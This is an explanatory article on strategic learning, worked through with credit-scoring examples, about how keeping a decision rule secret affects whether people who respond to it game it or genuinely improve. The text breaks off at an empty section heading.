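# Hidden decision rules in strategic learning: how withholding the classifier affects people's ability to improve their outcomes

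## Decision rules and the people who respond to them

Lenders, universities and employers often score people with a formula they keep secret, and the people they score still try to raise their scores. For example, someone in the United States who wants a loan at a lower interest rate will probably be judged by a score from FICO, which nearly all lenders there use. FICO publishes rough weights for five categories: payment history 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, new credit 10% and the mix of credit types 10%. The applicant can tell from these weights that paying bills on time matters a great deal, but not how many points a borrower loses for one late payment, or how FICO turns years of bills into a single measure of payment history. So the applicant asks friends, reads advice online, and spends time and money on whatever seems likely to help.

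*Strategic learning* is the branch of machine learning, close to game theory and economics, that studies situations in which a decision-maker scores people and those people change what the decision-maker measures. Researchers also call it strategic classification or incentive-aware machine learning, the name Podimata (2025) prefers in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. Most of its theory concerns applicants who know the scoring formula exactly. Work on applicants who do not know it dates mostly from 2020 onwards.

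### The basic model

A *feature* is an attribute that the decision-maker measures, such as payment history or a test score. The *decision rule* is the function that turns an applicant's features into a score or a yes-or-no decision. A rule that gives a yes-or-no decision is a *classifier*. *True quality* is what the decision-maker is trying to predict, such as the ability to repay, and features are proxies for it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give standardised testing as the textbook case: a school cares about what a student has learned but sees only the test score.

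Changing a feature costs money, time or effort. An applicant weighs that cost against what the change brings, and the *best response* is the change that leaves the largest gain after its cost. In symbols, an applicant with features x who faces a rule f picks new features x′ to maximise

value(x′; f) − cost(x, x′).

Podimata describes two common choices for the value. It can be the score itself, which suits an interest rate that falls with every extra point, or a fixed prize for passing a threshold, which suits a loan that the bank either grants or refuses. Everybody has some reason to change their features when the value is the score, but with a fixed prize only people slightly below the threshold change theirs, and they do so just enough to pass.

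Play then runs in a fixed order:

1. The decision-maker commits to a rule, without knowing which applicants will turn up.
2. Each applicant learns the rule and makes a best response to it.
3. The decision-maker sees the changed features, never the original ones, and applies the rule to them.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and cannot take the move back. Moving first lets the decision-maker work out how applicants would respond to each possible rule and choose the one that does best after they have responded. To do this, it needs to know the applicants' costs, which most papers assume it does, and what applicants believe the rule is.

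The model in this form comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which calls the decision-maker "Jury" and the applicant "Contestant". Acceptance is worth +1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so a rejected applicant will change their features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Applicants whom the rule already accepts change nothing. The decision-maker's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly, judged by their *original* features.

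The motivating example is school admission. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books is a useful predictor until parents learn that it is being used and buy books that nobody reads. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

The remedy is simple for one class of costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost *separable* when each state has a price and moving up costs the difference, as when a household with 50 books pays for 50 more to reach 100. Suppose the school wants to admit families whose books were originally worth more than t, and every family will spend up to 2 on extra books. The school sets the bar at t + 2. Families who started above t can reach it for less than 2, and the others stay out, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted. However, a family that started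 just above t, and already deserved admission, now has to buy books to get in.

Hardt and colleagues prove that with separable costs, a fast algorithm can learn a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. With arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. They also used 7,076 reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam, to simulate spammers who edited their messages in response to the filter. The new rule beat a standard classifier even when the spammers edited only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. The researchers picked rough numbers for those costs by hand, so the simulation is evidence about the method's robustness but provides little evidence about real spammers.

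### Gaming and improvement

Owning books without reading them does not make anyone a better student, but much of what applicants do does make them better qualified. Credit has examples of both kinds. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, describe borrowers who open dummy credit cards. The extra cards lower their credit utilisation, the share of their available credit that they are using, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay. This is called *gaming*. In *improvement*, a borrower becomes better able to repay loans on time, and the score rises because their true quality has risen.

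In the original model, the decision-maker is judged against applicants' original features, so every change counts as gaming. A borrower who pays off their debts is treated the same as one who collects credit cards and never uses them.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally define the distinction between improvement and gaming. They ask the counterfactual question of what a person's true quality would have been if that person had changed their features in a particular way. The improvement a rule induces is the average true quality after everyone has responded to the rule, minus the average before. They class the rule as encouraging improvement if this difference is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise.

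Whether the difference is positive depends on cause and effect, which correlations in past data often don't reveal. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case applicants who respond by contributing more really do improve. But if good engineers simply like to contribute, the extra contributions only raise applicants' scores. The company could see the same correlation in either case. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably induce improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which.

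A decision rule can lead people to improve even if it uses no feature that causes true quality. Miller and colleagues construct one such rule with a single feature, and applicants improve because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone. A lender that looked only at utilisation might get this result if, for most people, the easiest way to lower it were to pay down debt. The effect of a rule therefore depends as much on how hard features are to change as on which ones cause true quality.

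Kleinberg and Raghavan reach a related conclusion by modeling how people divide their effort. In their classroom example, a student can study, which raises both test and homework marks, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers. The teacher sees only the marks and chooses how to weight them. If the student can earn better marks by moving hours from studying to some mix of cheating and looking up answers, no weighting will make the student study. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the marks will. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) give improvement and manipulation separate costs and let either fail by chance, so an applicant may choose manipulation merely because honest work is less certain to succeed.

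The labels also reflect a judgement, usually the decision-maker's. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work arguing that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules that classify them, whichever label their response gets.

### Do applicants know the rule?

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, applicants know the decision rule exactly. Even when the decision-maker has to learn from a limited sample, applicants receive the finished rule in full. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the key assumption behind the field's results. It calls a rule that applicants know *transparent* and a rule that the decision-maker withholds *opaque*. The assumption remains standard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), for example, still defines the game with an applicant who always best-responds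 to a published classifier.

Podimata traces the habit of assuming that applicants fully know the decision rule to the older literature on Stackelberg games, where the first mover announces its strategy. She calls this assumption "far from the truth" for real applicants, but no single model of partial knowledge has replaced it. Ghalme and colleagues found that a rule built to withstand fully informed applicants can fail against less informed ones, so assuming full knowledge isn't always the cautious choice it appears to be.

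Hardt and his co-authors knew that many real rules are secret, but they wrote that secrecy as a defence "is not a robust solution to the problem," because details leak and outsiders can often learn the rule by watching its decisions. They did allow that secrecy might in some cases be necessary for accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn about leaks, and add that secrecy unfairly favours insiders who know how the system works. Ghalme and colleagues describe how outsiders in Germany organised a project, OpenSCHUFA, that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret score of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau.

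Firms hide their decision rules partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear that people will game them. Many credit-scoring rules are proprietary, as Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022) point out in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, and lenders don't want competitors to have their models. A rule can also be too complex for applicants to understand, even if no one meant to hide it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) lists such classifiers alongside proprietary ones.

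In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score of 100 to 999 points that people can add up themselves from twelve criteria. The bureau says that simplifying its system of scores and criteria made this possible, and Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the earlier number of criteria at about 100. The old formula was too complex for the bureau to just publish it and expect people to use it. According to ntv's *Bericht* (2026), the bureau still uses scores that consumers cannot see, and Hesse mentions a separate one for mortgages. German courts are still settling how much the bureau must explain. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent four such cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

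### A running example

Consider a lender that scores people on two features, payment history and savings. It measures each as a deviation from the average, so the average applicant sits at (0, 0). The rule puts a weight of 0.8 on payment history and 0.6 on savings:

score = 0.8 × payment history + 0.6 × savings.

The true weights, which say how much each feature contributes to the ability to repay, are also 0.8 and 0.6. Any change that raises the score therefore raises true quality by the same amount, so gaming is impossible. The effort needed to change the features equals half the squared distance moved, so small changes take little effort and each further step takes more than the one before.

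Suppose the applicant knows all this and raises payment history by a and savings by b. The net gain is

0.8a + 0.6b − ½(a² + b²).

Improving payment history further adds 0.8 per unit to the score at a marginal cost of a, so the person gains by continuing until a = 0.8. By the same reasoning, b = 0.6. The best response is to move by (0.8, 0.6), the same vector as the rule. The score rises by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, and true quality also rises by 1. The cost is ½ × (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.5.

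Applicants make the same move wherever they start. An applicant at (−1, 0) goes from a score of −0.8 to 0.2, while the average applicant goes from 0 to 1. They move alike because every point earns the same reward; with a pass mark, the two might behave quite differently.

Gaming reappears if the true weights change while the rule stays the same. If savings had no bearing on repayment, for example, the true weights would be (0.8, 0). Applicants would make the same move and their scores would still rise by 1, but their true quality would rise by only 0.64. The remaining 0.36 would be gaming, and each applicant would have spent 0.18 on it.

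The example is a special case of the model in Bechavod and colleagues, where a *cost matrix* A records how costly it is for a group to change each feature, alone or in combination. A fully informed applicant moves by A⁻¹w, where w is the list of weights in the rule. In the example, each feature has a cost of one and the two do not interact, so A is the identity matrix and the applicant moves by w. If payment history were twice as costly to change, the applicant would move by (0.4, 0.6) and gain 0.68 at a cost of 0.34, for a net gain of 0.34. Groups with different costs therefore make different changes even when everyone can read the rule.

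Bechavod and colleagues also require the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. Under that limit, and with the example's costs, no rule produces more improvement than (0.8, 0.6), which also predicts true quality as well as these two features allow. Because one rule gives the lender both accuracy and improvement, the example favours publishing about as strongly as any example could.

If the lender keeps the two weights secret, applicants have to act on an *estimated rule*, their guess at the real one. It is then unclear whether they will change their features less, change them in the wrong direction, or not try at all. It is also unclear who gains, since some people have better information than others and some can change their features more easily. The lender presumably chose secrecy for its own benefit, but it may not be better off either.

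## How applicants guess a rule they cannot see

An applicant who doesn't know the weights 0.8 and 0.6 may still learn about the rule from friends who share their scores, published hints about what the lender values, or a neighbour who got the loan. Researchers have modelled how applicants guess from each of these sources. The same applicant, with the same costs, behaves quite differently from one model to the next.

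### Learning from friends' scores

In the model of Bechavod and colleagues, the first applicants in each group know nothing about the rule, so they submit their features unchanged and receive scores. Later applicants see these features and scores only for people in their own group. They know the rule is a weighted sum of the features, and they estimate the weights by least squares, choosing those that minimize the sum of squared errors.

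Often many sets of weights fit equally well. Suppose the applicant's friends differ in payment history but all have exactly average savings, a value of 0. A friend with a payment history of 1 scores 0.8, and one at −0.5 scores −0.4. A weight of 0.8 on payment history fits perfectly, and the weight on savings could be anything because it is always multiplied by 0. Bechavod and colleagues have applicants pick the weights with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares, so the estimated rule is (0.8, 0).

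The same reasoning gives the general result. Let Π be the matrix that projects a vector onto the directions in which the friends vary. The true rule w splits into Πw and a remainder at right angles to every friend's features. The remainder adds nothing to any friend's score, so Πw alone fits all the scores exactly. Any other exact fit is Πw plus a nonzero vector at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras's theorem it has a larger norm. The applicant's estimate is the exact fit with the smallest norm, so it equals Πw as long as there are enough friends to cover every direction in which the group varies. The applicant responds to this estimate as they would to a published rule, and moves by A⁻¹Πw, where A is the cost matrix.

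With the example's costs, the applicant moves by (0.8, 0), improving their payment history by exactly the right amount but leaving their savings unchanged. Their score rises by 0.64 instead of 1, at a cost of 0.32, so their net gain is 0.32 instead of 0.5.

The directions that friends reveal can combine several features. If friends' savings rise one for one with their payment histories, the applicant can't tell which feature earns the points and splits the credit equally. The estimate is (0.7, 0.7), which is close to the truth, and acting on it nets 0.49. Suppose instead that friends with better payment histories have less in savings, one for one, perhaps because they empty their accounts to pay bills on time. Each step along that line earns 0.8 and loses 0.6, so the applicant sees scores rise slightly as savings fall. The applicant estimates (0.1, −0.1), runs their savings down a little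 and nets 0.01.

Costs can also lead applicants to change features they know nothing about. Suppose paying bills and saving compete for the same cash, and moving by (a, b) costs ½(a² + b² + ab). An applicant with the estimate (0.8, 0) now moves by about (1.07, −0.53), because they spend savings, which they believe are worth no points, to improve their payment history. They net about 0.11, compared with 0.35 if they had known the rule. Bechavod and colleagues call costs *decomposable* when changes inside the known directions and changes outside them have independent costs, which prevents this problem. For example, costs are decomposable when a group knows about some features and not others, and changing one feature doesn't affect the cost of changing another.

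Bechavod and colleagues justify the smallest-norm choice by risk aversion, arguing that applicants want to move only in directions that will surely help. The applicant who drains their savings shows that the formula doesn't always limit people to those directions. The estimate doesn't depend on risk aversion either, since someone who started with the same bell-shaped belief about every weight, centred on zero, would arrive at Πw by averaging. The assumption that people have no idea whether an unfamiliar feature helps or hurts is more doubtful. Someone who has merely heard that lenders like savings wouldn't put the weight on savings at zero.

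The model also assumes that scores are exact, so even a tiny difference in savings between two friends would be enough to reveal the weight on savings. Real groups vary at least a little in most directions, so in their simulations on a Taiwanese credit dataset with 24 features, Bechavod and colleagues kept the five directions in which each group varied most and treated the rest as unknown. Many lenders tell people only yes or no, so Ghalme and colleagues study applicants who try to learn a classifier instead.

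### Acting on a noisy signal

Avasarala and colleagues replace the friends with a signal about the weights themselves, such as the hints that credit bureaus publish about which features matter. The applicant sees

S = w + σZ,

where Z adds independent, normally distributed noise to each weight and σ sets how large the noise is. At σ = 0 the rule is public.

A *naive* applicant takes the signal at face value and moves by A⁻¹S. A *Bayesian* applicant already has a belief about the weights, with mean ω and variance γ² for each weight, and combines it with the signal. They move by

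A⁻¹[ω + β(S − ω)], where β = γ²/(γ² + σ²).

Applicants give weight β to the signal and 1 − β to their prior belief. The weight β is smaller when the signal is noisier or the prior is firmer.

Suppose both variances are 0.25, so β is one half. The applicant's prior mean is (0.6, 0.6), and the signal is (1.2, 0.2). A naive applicant moves by (1.2, 0.2). Their score rises by 1.08, more than a fully informed applicant's would, but after subtracting 0.74 for effort, they net only 0.34. A Bayesian applicant moves by (0.9, 0.4), halfway between the prior mean and the signal, and nets 0.475.

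With the example's costs, the net gain is 0.5 minus half the squared distance between the estimated rule and the real one. A prior therefore helps only if it moves the estimate closer to the real rule. If the signal were exact and the prior mean were (0, 1.2), the Bayesian applicant would move by (0.4, 0.9) and net 0.375, while the naive applicant would net 0.5.

Averaged over many signals, naive applicants still raise their scores by 1, because the noise is as likely to push effort up as down. But their average cost of effort grows with the noise, and their average net gain falls to 0.5 − σ². Once σ² passes 0.5, they would do better to ignore the signal and stay where they are. Bayesian applicants ignore the signal when it is noisy enough. In the limit they move by A⁻¹ω, so even under complete secrecy they still act on their prior beliefs.

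Avasarala and colleagues also connect this model to the one with friends by using Πw as the prior mean. If an applicant learns (0.8, 0) from friends and then receives an accurate signal with the same variance as the prior, they move by (0.8, 0.3), for a net gain of 0.455.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) first proposed the naive response, for yes-or-no decisions, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. Each applicant perceives slightly wrong weights and responds to those, so some stop short of the pass mark and others go past it. The proposal was meant to fix a problem with the standard model, which assumes that everyone knows the pass mark and can hit it exactly. The model therefore predicts that scores will pile up at the mark and leave a gap just below, which often doesn't happen. FICO scores from 2003 show no pile-up at 620, then a common cut-off for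 prime-rate loans. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did pile up at the pass marks, but this was because teachers raised scores that fell just short, and the pile-ups disappeared after the state reformed its grading.

The smooth FICO scores are weak evidence that borrowers didn't know the rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cut-offs and look at other features, and either would smooth the scores even if borrowers knew the rules. They also argue that people would miss their target even under a public rule, because they don't fully control their features.

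A pass mark changes the consequences of a wrong guess. Suppose the lender grants a loan worth 0.7 to anyone who scores at least 1. The average applicant starts at 0 and can reach 1 at a cost of 0.5. If they know the weights but think the mark is 0.8, they spend 0.32 and the lender turns them down. If they think it is 1.1, they spend 0.605 and get the loan, but spend 0.105 more than they needed to. If they think it is 1.3, they expect to have to spend 0.845, which is more than the loan is worth, so they don't try.

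In *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022) simulated applicants whose guesses scatter around the true cut-off. Half of the guesses are too low. Some applicants guessed too high and gave up, and others guessed too low and failed again. The simulated applicants treat their guess as certain. People who knew how unsure they were would probably aim above their best guess, because falling just short wastes all their effort and going slightly over wastes little.

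### Guarding against the worst rule

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies applicants who, unlike Bayesian ones, have no probabilities for the possible rules. The decision-maker announces a set of rules that includes the real one, and applicants judge each move by whichever rule in the set would treat it worst. With this *max-min* response to a yes-or-no decision, applicants find the easiest change that would get them accepted under every rule in the set, and make it if the loan is worth the effort. Otherwise they change nothing.

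Suppose the lender announces that it will use either the real weights, (0.8, 0.6), or savings alone, (0, 1), with the same pass mark of 1. The average applicant can pass both rules at a minimum cost of 0.625 by moving to (0.5, 1). If the loan is worth 0.7, they do so, at a cost 0.125 higher than passing the real rule alone. If it is worth 0.6, they don't try, although passing the real rule would have cost only 0.5. Another applicant at (1.25, 0) already passes the real rule, but raises their savings to 1, at a cost of 0.5, in case the lender uses the other one.

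Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. Candidates who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both.

Cautious applicants make changes only if they can guarantee acceptance. Suppose the lender gives a range for each weight, and the pass mark is above 0, the score of the average applicant. If the range for at least one feature excludes zero, applicants know which way that feature counts, and a large enough change in it will satisfy every rule the ranges allow. If every range includes zero, all the weights might be zero, so no amount of effort guarantees acceptance and none of them makes a change.

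An applicant who plans for the worst case gives an unlikely rule as much weight as a likely one. Suppose the applicant thought there was only a 1% chance that the lender would use savings alone. Moving by (0.8, 0.6) would then bring an expected net gain of about 0.19 on a loan worth 0.7, compared with a certain gain of 0.075 from satisfying both rules. Most people would surely choose the first option. Hikri and Rosenfeld say their model suits applicants who prefer a guarantee to good odds. The applicants in *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) also know only a set of possibilities, the fairness constraints that the decision-maker might be applying, but they assign each one a probability and update it after each round of decisions.

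### Copying people who were accepted

An applicant can copy someone who got the loan without estimating the weights. If a neighbour at (1, 0.6) was accepted and the applicant matches both features exactly, the lender will accept the applicant too, as long as it still uses the same rule and looks at nothing else. Matching the neighbour is worthwhile because it costs 0.68 and the loan is worth 0.7, though the applicant could have qualified at a cost of 0.5.

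How much copying helps an applicant depends on who is nearby. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) models applicants who move close to an accepted peer because the decision-maker has to treat similar people alike. Two applicants with identical features can have different options under the same rule if one has an accepted peer within reach and the other doesn't.

In the simulations of Barsotti and colleagues, people copy what others *do*. An imitator's change in features is

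(1 − α) × their own best response + α × the average change among a random sample of others,

where α is the strength of imitation. Suppose α is one half, and in the sample one person in four makes the full move of (0.8, 0.6) while the rest do nothing. The sample's average is (0.2, 0.15), so the imitator moves by (0.5, 0.375). Their score reaches 0.625, well short of the pass mark of 1, and they have spent about 0.2 for nothing.

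In these simulations, the more applicants imitated each other, the fewer unqualified people got accepted by faking their features. People just below the cut-off faked too little, because some of those they copied weren't trying. People far below it faked a little, to no effect. All of them knew the cut-off almost exactly, so they fell short because of copying rather than because the rule was secret. A later paper, *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), lets faking or improving spread through a population according to how well each has succeeded, so nobody has to calculate a best response.

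In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) consider applicants who know the cut-off but can't foresee their own results. A student knows roughly how qualified students score, and can try to match them by working hard or by paying a qualified stand-in to sit the exam. Suppose 80% of qualified students pass, as do 40% of those who work hard but fail to become qualified. If half of those who work hard become qualified, hard work gives a 60% chance of passing. If the school catches one stand-in in five, cheating gives a 64% chance. If admission is worth 1, a student who knows the cut-off will still cheat unless the burden of cheating is at least 0.04 greater than that of studying.

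### How effort goes wrong

The models differ in their attitude to risk as well as in what applicants know.

| Model | What the applicant knows | How they fill the gap | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' scores | Exact scores within their own circle | Zero weight on anything those scores can't reveal | Cautious in estimating, neutral in acting |
| Noisy signal, naive | One rough reading of each weight | They see no gap | They see no risk |
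| Noisy signal, Bayesian | The same reading, and how noisy it is | Prior belief | Neutral |
| Worst case | A set that contains the real rule | The harshest rule for each move | Extremely averse |
| Copying changes | What other people did | The average of others' changes | Depends on whom they copy |

When every point earns the same reward, two Bayesian applicants with a neutral attitude, the same best guess and the same costs make the same move, even if one is nearly certain and the other has almost no idea. Real people who are very unsure might hold back, and these formulas don't account for that.

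With that kind of reward and the example's costs, any move is some multiple c of the ideal move (0.8, 0.6), plus a part at right angles to it. The move raises the score by c. The part at right angles is effort on the wrong feature. It takes effort but doesn't change the score, because the gain from one feature cancels the loss from the other. The naive applicant who moved by (1.2, 0.2) had c = 1.08, so they moved nearly the right amount overall, and almost all of their loss came from doing too much about payment history and too little about savings.

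The applicant does too little if c is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. The net gain from this part of the move is c − ½c², so overshooting the ideal by 50% gives the same gain as undershooting it by 50%, and the gain falls to zero at c = 2. An applicant whose friends are all exactly average does nothing (c = 0), because they can learn nothing from their friends' scores.

Random errors of this kind cancel out across a population, at least in their effect on average scores, but shared misconceptions add up, as when most borrowers overrate the same feature. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) shows when people who misjudge the weights put too much or too little effort into particular features, and its user studies support the idea that people's responses to algorithms are biased.

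Applicants can also make too much or too little effort when their knowledge of the rule is accurate but local. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) considers applicants who may know only how steeply the score rises from where they stand, and who assume that it keeps rising at that rate. If the score is a weighted sum, this works as well as knowing the rule. But suppose each extra unit of savings earns less than the last, so that s units earn s − ¼s² points, and the effort of saving them is equivalent to losing ½s² points. An applicant at zero sees a slope of 1 and saves 1 unit, for a net gain of 0.25 points. Saving two thirds of a unit would be best, with a net gain of 0.33. If the score rose faster with each unit, the same reasoning would make applicants save too little.

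## Whether effort aimed at a hidden rule improves true quality

An applicant who guesses the rule wrongly wastes some effort but may still become better able to repay. In the running example, any points they gain are real improvement, because the rule uses the true weights.

However, a lender doesn't have to use the true weights. Bechavod and colleagues study a lender that chooses its rule to maximize applicants' total true quality, taking into account what applicants won't see. Few real lenders have this goal, but even this lender's rule can leave one group less able to repay than before.

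### One hidden rule for two groups

The model has two groups of applicants, each with its own circle of friends and its own cost matrix. Let w* be the list of true weights. Applicants in group g respond to a hidden rule w by moving A_g⁻¹Π_g w, where Π_g keeps only the part of the rule that their friends' scores reveal. Their true quality therefore changes by

I_g(w) = w* · A_g⁻¹Π_g w.

The lender chooses w to maximize I₁ + I₂. It must use the same rule for both groups, as regulators often require, and the squared weights can add up to at most 1. Both groups count equally in the sum, even if one has 100 applicants and the other has 10,000.

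Bechavod and colleagues show that the best rule is

w = (Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹)w* ÷ ‖(Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹)w*‖,

where the double bars mean the length of the vector. The formula is easier to read if v_g stands for Π_gA_g⁻¹w*. Group g's improvement under any rule w is then just v_g · w. This is largest when w points the same way as v_g, so v_g is the direction of the rule that would be best for group g alone, and its length is how much the group would improve under that rule. The lender adds v₁ and v₂ and scales the result to length 1. A group with more to gain has a longer v_g and so more influence on the rule.

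The best hidden rule usually differs from the true weights, even if every feature is equally easy to change. Suppose a lender uses payment history, savings and job tenure, with true weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group learns the lender's weights on payment history and job tenure from friends, and the other learns those on savings and job tenure. If the lender uses the true weights, each group improves by 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, for a total of 10/9, or about 1.11.

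Here v₁ = (2/3, 0, 1/3) and v₂ = (0, 2/3, 1/3), which sum to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The best rule therefore gives all three features the same weight, 1/√3 or about 0.58, and the total improvement rises to 2/√3, or about 1.15. Job tenure matters only half as much as the other features, but the lender gives it equal weight because both groups can act on it. If the lender published the rule, everyone would work on all three features, the best rule would be the true weights, and the total improvement would rise further, to 2.

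### A rule that makes one group worse

Both groups improve in that example, but Bechavod and colleagues also construct one in which a group gets worse. They give it as bare matrices:

- costs A₁ = [[1, 2], [2, 5]] and A₂ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]
- projections Π₁ = [[½, −½], [−½, ½]] and Π₂ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
- true weights w* = (0, 1).

Suppose the first feature is borrowing, the second is income, and only income affects the ability to repay. Group 1 consists of employees, who can pay off loans out of higher earnings, so raising income and cutting borrowing together takes little effort. Group 2 consists of shopkeepers, who borrow to buy stock. The easiest way for them to borrow less is to shrink the business, which also lowers their income.

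The groups also have different information. Among the employees' friends, each extra unit of income comes with one unit less borrowing, so employees can't tell which of the two raises the score. The shopkeepers' friends all have average income and differ only in how much they borrow, so shopkeepers learn nothing about the weight on income.

For employees, v₁ = (−1.5, 1.5), and for shopkeepers, v₂ = (0.25, 0). Dividing their sum, (−1.25, 1.5), by its length of about 1.95 gives the lender's best rule, (−0.64, 0.77). The lender penalises borrowing, even though it has no effect on repayment, because each unit of penalty raises employees' true quality by 1.5 and lowers shopkeepers' by only 0.25.

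The employees give the two features equal weight and estimate the rule as (−0.70, 0.70). They cut their borrowing by 4.93 and raise their income by 2.11, so their true quality rises by 2.11.

The shopkeepers estimate the rule as (−0.64, 0), so they borrow less. Cutting borrowing by d takes 2d² of effort if they hold income steady, but only d² if they let income fall by d/2. They let it fall because they believe income earns no points. The best d under their estimate is 0.32, so their income falls by 0.16. Their true quality falls by the same amount, because repayment depends only on income.

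The shopkeepers also lose by their own standards. They expect to gain 0.20 points at a cost of 0.10, but the fall in income, which they thought harmless, takes away 0.12 points. Their score therefore rises by only 0.08, which leaves them with a net loss of 0.02. The lender sees their scores rise even though they have become worse at repaying.

Bechavod and colleagues don't compare this outcome with the one under a published rule, which can be calculated from the same matrices. The first row of the table is their example, and the other rows are additional calculations.

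| Rule (borrowing, income) | Do applicants know it? | Employees' improvement | Shopkeepers' improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden rule (−0.64, 0.77) | No | 2.11 | −0.16 | 1.95 |
| The same rule, published | Yes | 2.05 | 0.03 | 2.08 |
| Best published rule (−0.81, 0.58) | Yes | 2.21 | −0.06 | 2.15 |
| True weights (0, 1) | No | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| True weights (0, 1) | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

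If the lender published its rule and changed nothing else, shopkeepers would see that income counts and would improve slightly. But a lender that still wanted the largest total would then choose a new rule with a heavier penalty on borrowing, and shopkeepers would get worse again, though by less than under secrecy. In this example, secrecy increases the harm but isn't necessary for it, because unequal costs are enough if the lender is willing to accept one group's losses in exchange for another's gains.

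The last two rows show that publication can also reduce improvement. When the true weights are hidden, employees mistakenly believe that borrowing less earns points. Borrowing less also makes it easier for them to raise income, so they raise it further than they otherwise would. Publishing the rule corrects the mistake, and their improvement falls from 1.5 to 1. They are still better off because the extra effort wasn't worth it to them, and their net gain after accounting for effort rises from 0.25 to 0.5. So even under a perfectly accurate rule, the choice that is best for an applicant may not be the one that most improves their ability to repay.

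### When no group gets worse

Under the lender's best hidden rule, group g's improvement is

(‖v_g‖² + v₁ · v₂) ÷ ‖v₁ + v₂‖.

The first term is the group's gain from its own influence on the rule, and the second is the effect of the other group's influence. A group gets worse only if v₁ · v₂ is negative, meaning the two groups' best rules conflict, and larger in magnitude than ‖v_g‖². For the shopkeepers, the first term is 0.06 and the second is −0.38. The two groups can't both get worse. If one does, it is the group with the shorter v_g, which has less to gain from a rule made for it alone.

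Bechavod and colleagues ask when a group is safe whatever the true weights happen to be. They prove that this holds exactly when the matrix

(A₁⁻¹Π₁ + A₂⁻¹Π₂)Π_gA_g⁻¹ + A_g⁻¹Π_g(Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹)

is positive semidefinite, which means that multiplying it by any vector on both sides never gives a negative number. With w* as the vector, the result is twice the top line of the fraction above, so the condition rules out harmful conflicts for every possible w*.

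The condition holds, for example, when the groups' information doesn't overlap, meaning that every direction one group knows about is at right angles to every direction the other knows about. Then v₁ · v₂ = 0, and neither group can get worse. The lender can set each group's incentives separately because each group responds to a different part of the rule.

Secrecy can even raise the total improvement in this case. Suppose employees see only the weight on borrowing, and a second group sees only the weight on income. Raising income is easier for employees if they borrow less, and easier for the second group if they borrow more. The best hidden rule penalises borrowing, which only employees notice, and the total improvement is 2.24. If the lender published its rule, a penalty on borrowing would help one group exactly as much as it hurt the other, so the best rule would reward income alone, for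 a total of 2. The hidden rule thus works like two separate rules, which the requirement to treat both groups alike was meant to prevent.

Bechavod and colleagues also incorrectly state that no group can get worse if the groups' cost matrices are proportional (for example, if every change is twice as costly for one group as for the other). From this they conclude that differences in information can't cause harm by themselves. In their proof, they infer that Π₂Π₁ is positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are never negative. That inference is valid only for symmetric matrices, and a product of two projections is usually not symmetric.

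The running example's two features and equal, unlinked costs are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the true weights are 0.14 on payment history and 0.99 on savings. In group 1, each unit of better payment history among friends comes with one unit less in savings. In group 2, friends all have average savings. The lender's best hidden rule is (−0.55, 0.83), which penalises a good payment history even though payment history helps to predict repayment. Group 1 can't separate the two features, so the penalty makes its members save more, and they improve by 0.59. Group 2 can detect only the penalty, so its members let their payment histories slip and get worse by 0.08. If the lender published its rule, it would choose the true weights and both groups would improve by 1, so group 2's decline is due entirely to secrecy.

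The result about proportional costs does hold if the order of the two projections doesn't matter (Π₁Π₂ = Π₂Π₁). This is true, for instance, if each group knows the exact weights on some features and nothing about the rest. With proportional costs the condition is also necessary, because if the order matters, a group gets worse under some true weights. People who know about individual features are therefore safer than people who, like the employees, know only about combinations of features.

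### Rules chosen for accuracy

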